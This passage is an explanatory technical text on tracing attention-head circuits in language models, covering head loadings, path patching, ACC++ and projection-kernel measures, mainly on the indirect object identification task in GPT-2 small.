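$$\sum_{k \le j} a_{jk}^{h}\; f^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, x_k$$

In a made-up example, one head attends to $k$ with a weight of 0.9, but its OV circuit turns the vector there into only 0.1 of $f$, so it contributes 0.09. Another head has a weight of 0.3 and an OV result of 4, so it contributes 1.2. Ranking by attention would put the wrong head first, so it is safer to multiply the attention weight by the OV result for every earlier head.

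Choosing $k$ by looking at the tokens can fail. In the Zambia passage, only one earlier word was related to Zambia, but in other texts the feature may have come from a position whose token looks unrelated. A search by tokens would then fail for the same reason that reading the later head by tokens failed. The ranking also cannot identify an MLP as the component that wrote the feature, because MLPs have no attention patterns.

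### Head loadings

Kamath and colleagues automated this step for their attribution graphs. Take a source feature $f_s$ with strength $\beta_s$ at position $k$ and a target feature $f_t$ with strength $\beta_t$ at position $j$, one layer later. The loading of head $h$ is the part of the link between them that passes through that head:

$$\ell_h = \beta_s\, \beta_t \left(f_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, f_s\right) a_{jk}^{h}$$

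The factor in brackets is how much of the target feature the head's OV circuit produces from one unit of the source feature. If the strengths are 2 and 3, this factor is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the loading is 2.4. Another head with the same attention weight and a factor of 0.05 would have a loading of 0.24. The rest of the link goes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

The formula works only for features in neighbouring layers. Between features further apart, information can stay at its current position at each layer or move through any of that layer's heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options for one layer, 2,197 combinations for three and about 138 billion for ten. These counts leave out the different positions where the information could stop on the way. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so we cannot list each path's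 contribution.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and calculating links only between neighbouring layers. Each link then passes through at most one head in sequence. Several heads in the same layer may carry it in parallel, but the list of their loadings is short.

With dictionaries on the residual stream, however, links have to pass through the model's own MLPs, which are not linear. The earlier attribution graphs avoided this by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, which kept every link linear. Kamath and colleagues estimate the links through MLPs from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for any input below 1, and its input on this text is 0.9. The gradient is zero, although an input of 2 would switch the neuron on. A link through an MLP may therefore hold only for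 the text at hand, or make no sense to a reader.

A loading also takes the earlier head's attention weight as given. One can find out why that head attended to $k$ by applying QK attribution to it, then repeating the process on earlier components.

### Tracing a circuit by patching

Researchers have tried many tracing methods on the same task, indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, which assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. They traced backwards from the output and described a circuit of 26 heads.

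The heads nearest the output, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the final "to" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name. To check the copying, they multiplied the vector at a name by each head's OV matrix and looked at which words the result promoted. For the three name movers, the name was among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The same check works for any feature when the result is compared with the feature's direction instead of with words.

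The heat map of a name mover connects "to" with a name but doesn't explain why it is the right name. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the name movers' queries. They expected the key at "Mary" to hold little that was relevant, because the name comes so early in the sentence. They concluded that the choice takes three steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name is a repeat. They write this there, along with information about where the name first occurred.
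2. At "to", four other heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
3. The copied information changes the name movers' queries, so they attend less to both occurrences of "John" and more to "Mary".

The last step is Q-composition. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path patching, a technique they had introduced to find the name movers. The older technique, activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output on another text, and every later component receives the replacement. Path patching sends the replacement only to chosen receivers, in this case the name movers' queries. MLPs in between can respond to it, but other heads cannot. Wang and colleagues measured how much patching each earlier head reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

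The other text determines what the test can detect. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but repeats no name. If the other text had also repeated a name, the replacement would have left the information about repetition intact, and the heads that pass it on might have looked unimportant.

### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues also found "backup name movers", heads that do little in the intact model but start copying "Mary" when the name movers are disabled. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it can make an important head look unimportant.

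Self-repair can also hide which head wrote a feature. For example, a head in layer 3 might write a feature at "a", and a head in layer 9 might attend to "a" because of it. If we remove the layer-3 head's output from the residual stream, a head in layer 6 may write the same feature in its place. The layer-9 head would then still attend to "a", even though the layer-3 head wrote the feature in the normal run.

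Patching only the connection from the layer-3 head to the layer-9 head's key avoids this, because the layer-6 head keeps its normal output. But it misses anything the layer-3 head contributes through the layer-6 head. If the direct patch lowers the attention score but removing the layer-3 head entirely does not, other components have probably compensated. If only the full removal lowers it, the layer-3 head's influence goes through other heads. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did in the Aunt Sally experiment, prevents only some of the compensation, since frozen heads can still copy different information.

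### What the heads wrote

Wang and colleagues knew that the S-inhibition heads passed on something about the position of the repeated name, but not what. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their dictionaries for GPT-2 small's attention layers to find out. They deleted features one at a time from the output of layer 5 at the second "John", and three of these deletions clearly affected the answer. Two of the three features were active when the repeated name had first appeared before "and", and the other when it had first appeared after "and".

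This suggested that the model tracks which side of "and" the name was on, not its numerical position. To test this without the dictionary, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. Some of these sentences had different names, added filler at the start and a longer gap between the two occurrences, but kept the name on the same side of "and". With these replacements, the model kept about 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against deleting the outputs altogether. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The model therefore relies heavily on the word "and", though it may also use some other cue.

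All three features came mainly from head 5.5, the induction head in which Cao and colleagues found components for names. Its attention pattern looks like ordinary induction whether the name came before or after "and". One head can therefore write different features with the same attention pattern, so knowing which head wrote a feature isn't enough to identify the feature.

Kissane and colleagues then followed the features from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. On the key side, the main features marked names that follow "and". The effect depended on the order of the names:

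| Start of the sentence | Name after "and" | Effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary", then John again | Mary (right) | Raised |
| "Mary and John", then John again | John (wrong) | Lowered |

The S-inhibition head therefore suppresses the wrong name and, in one of the two orders, also helps to select the right one. Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variation in these scores, while terms with dictionary errors explained about 15%. The name movers' keys also mattered more than Wang and colleagues had expected.

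### Tracing attention in a single run

Patching needs a suitable second text and a separate run for each component tested. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Franco and Crovella looked for a way to trace a circuit from one ordinary run. Most earlier heads affect a later head's queries or keys, so listing the ones that do doesn't help. In GPT-2 small, a head's keys depend only on a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, but even a vector in a random direction has on average a twelfth of its squared length in that subspace.

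To separate the important contributions, they applied singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix. This gives pairs of directions, $u_r$ for queries and $v_r$ for keys, each with a size $\sigma_r$. The attention score becomes a sum with one term per pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, (u_r \cdot x_i)\, (v_r \cdot x_j)$$

For GPT-2 small there are 64 terms. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less, which typically left 20 or fewer, and often two or three. The directions come from the head's weights, so the method doesn't require training a dictionary, but each direction isn't guaranteed to represent a single property.

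Their next method, attention-causal communication (ACC), appeared in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). Given a head that attends from one position to another, ACC searches for the fewest earlier components and the fewest directions such that, if those components had not written in those directions, the head would not have attended there. It chooses the directions first and then the components. ACC++, from Franco and colleagues, considers each combination of component and direction separately. It works as follows:

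1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight, and decide whether to examine the query side or the key side.
2. Split what each earlier component wrote on that side along the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives 9,216 candidates on each side.
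3. Rank the candidates by their estimated contribution to the attention weight.
4. Remove candidates from the top of the list, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads whose output was among the candidates removed.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Let $c_k$ be what a candidate adds to the score of key position $k$. One multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0, where every position has the same weight, to 1, where the weights are the real ones. If $a_k(t)$ is the weight of position $k$ along the way, the candidate's contribution to the weight on $j$ is

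$$\int_0^1 a_j(t) \left( c_j - \sum_{k} a_k(t)\, c_k \right) dt$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds at $j$ with the attention-weighted average of what it adds elsewhere, so a candidate that raises every score equally contributes nothing. The contributions of all candidates add up to the difference between the actual weight on $j$ and an equal share.

In their main experiments, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 divided by $n$, where $n$ is the number of positions to choose from. At the end of a 16-token sentence, removal stops when the weight falls below about 0.16.

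### Why it matters to work after softmax

The original ACC replaced softmax with a simpler measure, relative attention. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster by Franco and Crovella, defines this as a position's score minus the average score of all the other positions. The measure is linear, so one can divide it exactly among components. But it weights all the other positions equally, whereas softmax gives far more weight to those with high scores.

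Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attended position has a score of 5, one rival has 4, and 18 other positions have −5. The attention weight is 0.73. Two candidates helped to produce it:

| What the candidate does | Contribution to relative attention | Attention weight without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the 18 weak positions by 2 each | 1.89 | 0.73 |
| Lowers the strong rival by 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

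Relative attention makes the first candidate look more than 20 times as important, although removing it hardly changes the weight. A trace based on this measure would include a component that had almost no effect on where the head attended.

Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification in three models with both methods. A node in these circuits is a component acting at particular positions, and an edge is a signal that one component sends to another:

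| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

The reduction comes from working after softmax and from pairing each component with a direction, and these totals don't separate the two effects. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction. Removing sets of traced signals changed the models' task performance much more than removing random signals did, which is evidence that the traced signals affect the output and not just the attention weights.

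To test whether people could understand the signals, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. A model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest and newest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass it.

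ACC++ has two limits as a way to find which component wrote a feature. On the key side, it removes a component's output in the chosen direction from every key position at once, so a component that ACC++ identifies may have either raised the score of the attended position or lowered the score of another position. ACC++ also doesn't trace back through MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the signal, it doesn't show which heads supplied the MLP's input.

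### The same head with different signals

ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, so Franco and colleagues could compare them across prompts. The circuits fell into two groups in GPT-2 small, depending on which name came first, and into smaller groups in Pythia 160M, depending on the wording of the sentence.

The difference in GPT-2 small was mostly in the signals that name mover 9.9 received. In a sentence that begins with Jack and Kelly and then repeats Jack, four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the final "to", and the match made head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure.

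This agrees quite well with the 2024 result. "Second item in a parallel pair" and "name after 'and'" could easily describe the same information, and both studies found it on the key side. Only one study used trained dictionaries, so the agreement is unlikely to come from either method alone. The descriptions are less certain, because one is based on a language model's summary and the other on what Kissane and colleagues call shallow investigation.

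Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. It used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but some of the signals between them were language-specific. A circuit that lists only heads would not show these differences.

### Measuring connections from the weights

One can also look for likely writers without running the model. An earlier head can affect a later head's keys directly only if it writes in directions that the later head's QK circuit reads, and this depends on the weights. Elhage and colleagues measured the connection with a composition score. For K-composition between an earlier head $h$ and a later head $h'$, the score is

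$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\, W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}$$

The bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is high when $h$ writes most strongly in the directions that $h'$ reads most strongly.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few dominant directions can determine this score. It also changes substantially when one simplifies the weights before measuring. They propose comparing only the subspaces in which one head writes and the other reads. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the principal angles $\theta_m$ between the two subspaces, which measure how closely their directions line up:

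$$\sum_{m} \cos^2 \theta_m$$

If two subspaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, this score equals the number of shared directions. For heads in GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64 and would be about 5.3 for two random subspaces.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the projection kernel and the composition score on the heads with known roles in indirect object identification. They ranked pairs of heads by connection strength and checked how well the top of each ranking picked out these heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For connections to keys, the projection kernel scored 0.45 and the composition score 0.35. For connections to queries, the scores were 0.45 and 0.23. These results show how well each measure finds heads with known roles, not how well it finds pairs that actually communicate.

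The projection kernel also misses some connections that Wang and colleagues reported, such as those from the heads that detect repeats to the S-inhibition heads' keys. Both measures leave out MLPs, and neither shows what a head wrote on a particular text. They can shorten the list of candidate heads when a model has thousands, but a low score doesn't rule a head out.

### What would count as proof

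Suppose the claim is that head $h$ wrote feature $f$ at position $j$, and that a later head attends there because of $f$. Four results together would make a strong case:

1. On the text in question, the output of $h$ accounts for a large share of $f$ at $j$.
2. Subtracting only this part of the output from the later head's key at $j$ lowers the attention score and moves attention elsewhere. Subtracting a vector of the same length in another direction doesn't.
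3. Adding the same part to the key at a position that lacks the feature raises that position's score.
4. Changing the word from which $h$ copied changes what it writes at $j$, and patching just that change into the later head's key changes its attention as predicted.

Each result rules out a different mistake. A high loading isn't enough, because the later head may ignore the feature that $h$ writes. Removing $h$'s output can disrupt the later head for reasons unrelated to $f$, so the subtraction needs a control and the addition is a useful check. The edit to the text shows that $h$ carries information from the suspected word and doesn't write the same thing in every context.

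Wang and colleagues path-patched whole heads, which replaces everything a head sends. This shows that the connection matters but not which feature matters, so it doesn't give the second result. ACC++ isolates smaller pieces of a head's output, but to give that result, its key-side removals would have to be restricted to position $j$.

Sometimes several heads write the feature together. Four heads wrote the signal at "Kelly", for example, and removing any one of them might leave enough of it for the name mover to find the name. In such cases, one should test the heads together and report each one's share of the feature.

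The head that wrote the feature at $j$ may also have copied it from a position where another component wrote it, so the search has to continue until a single token or a short group of tokens is enough to explain the feature. If an MLP produced the feature along the way, ACC++ cannot trace it further back, and attribution graphs with a dictionary at every layer can do so only approximately.
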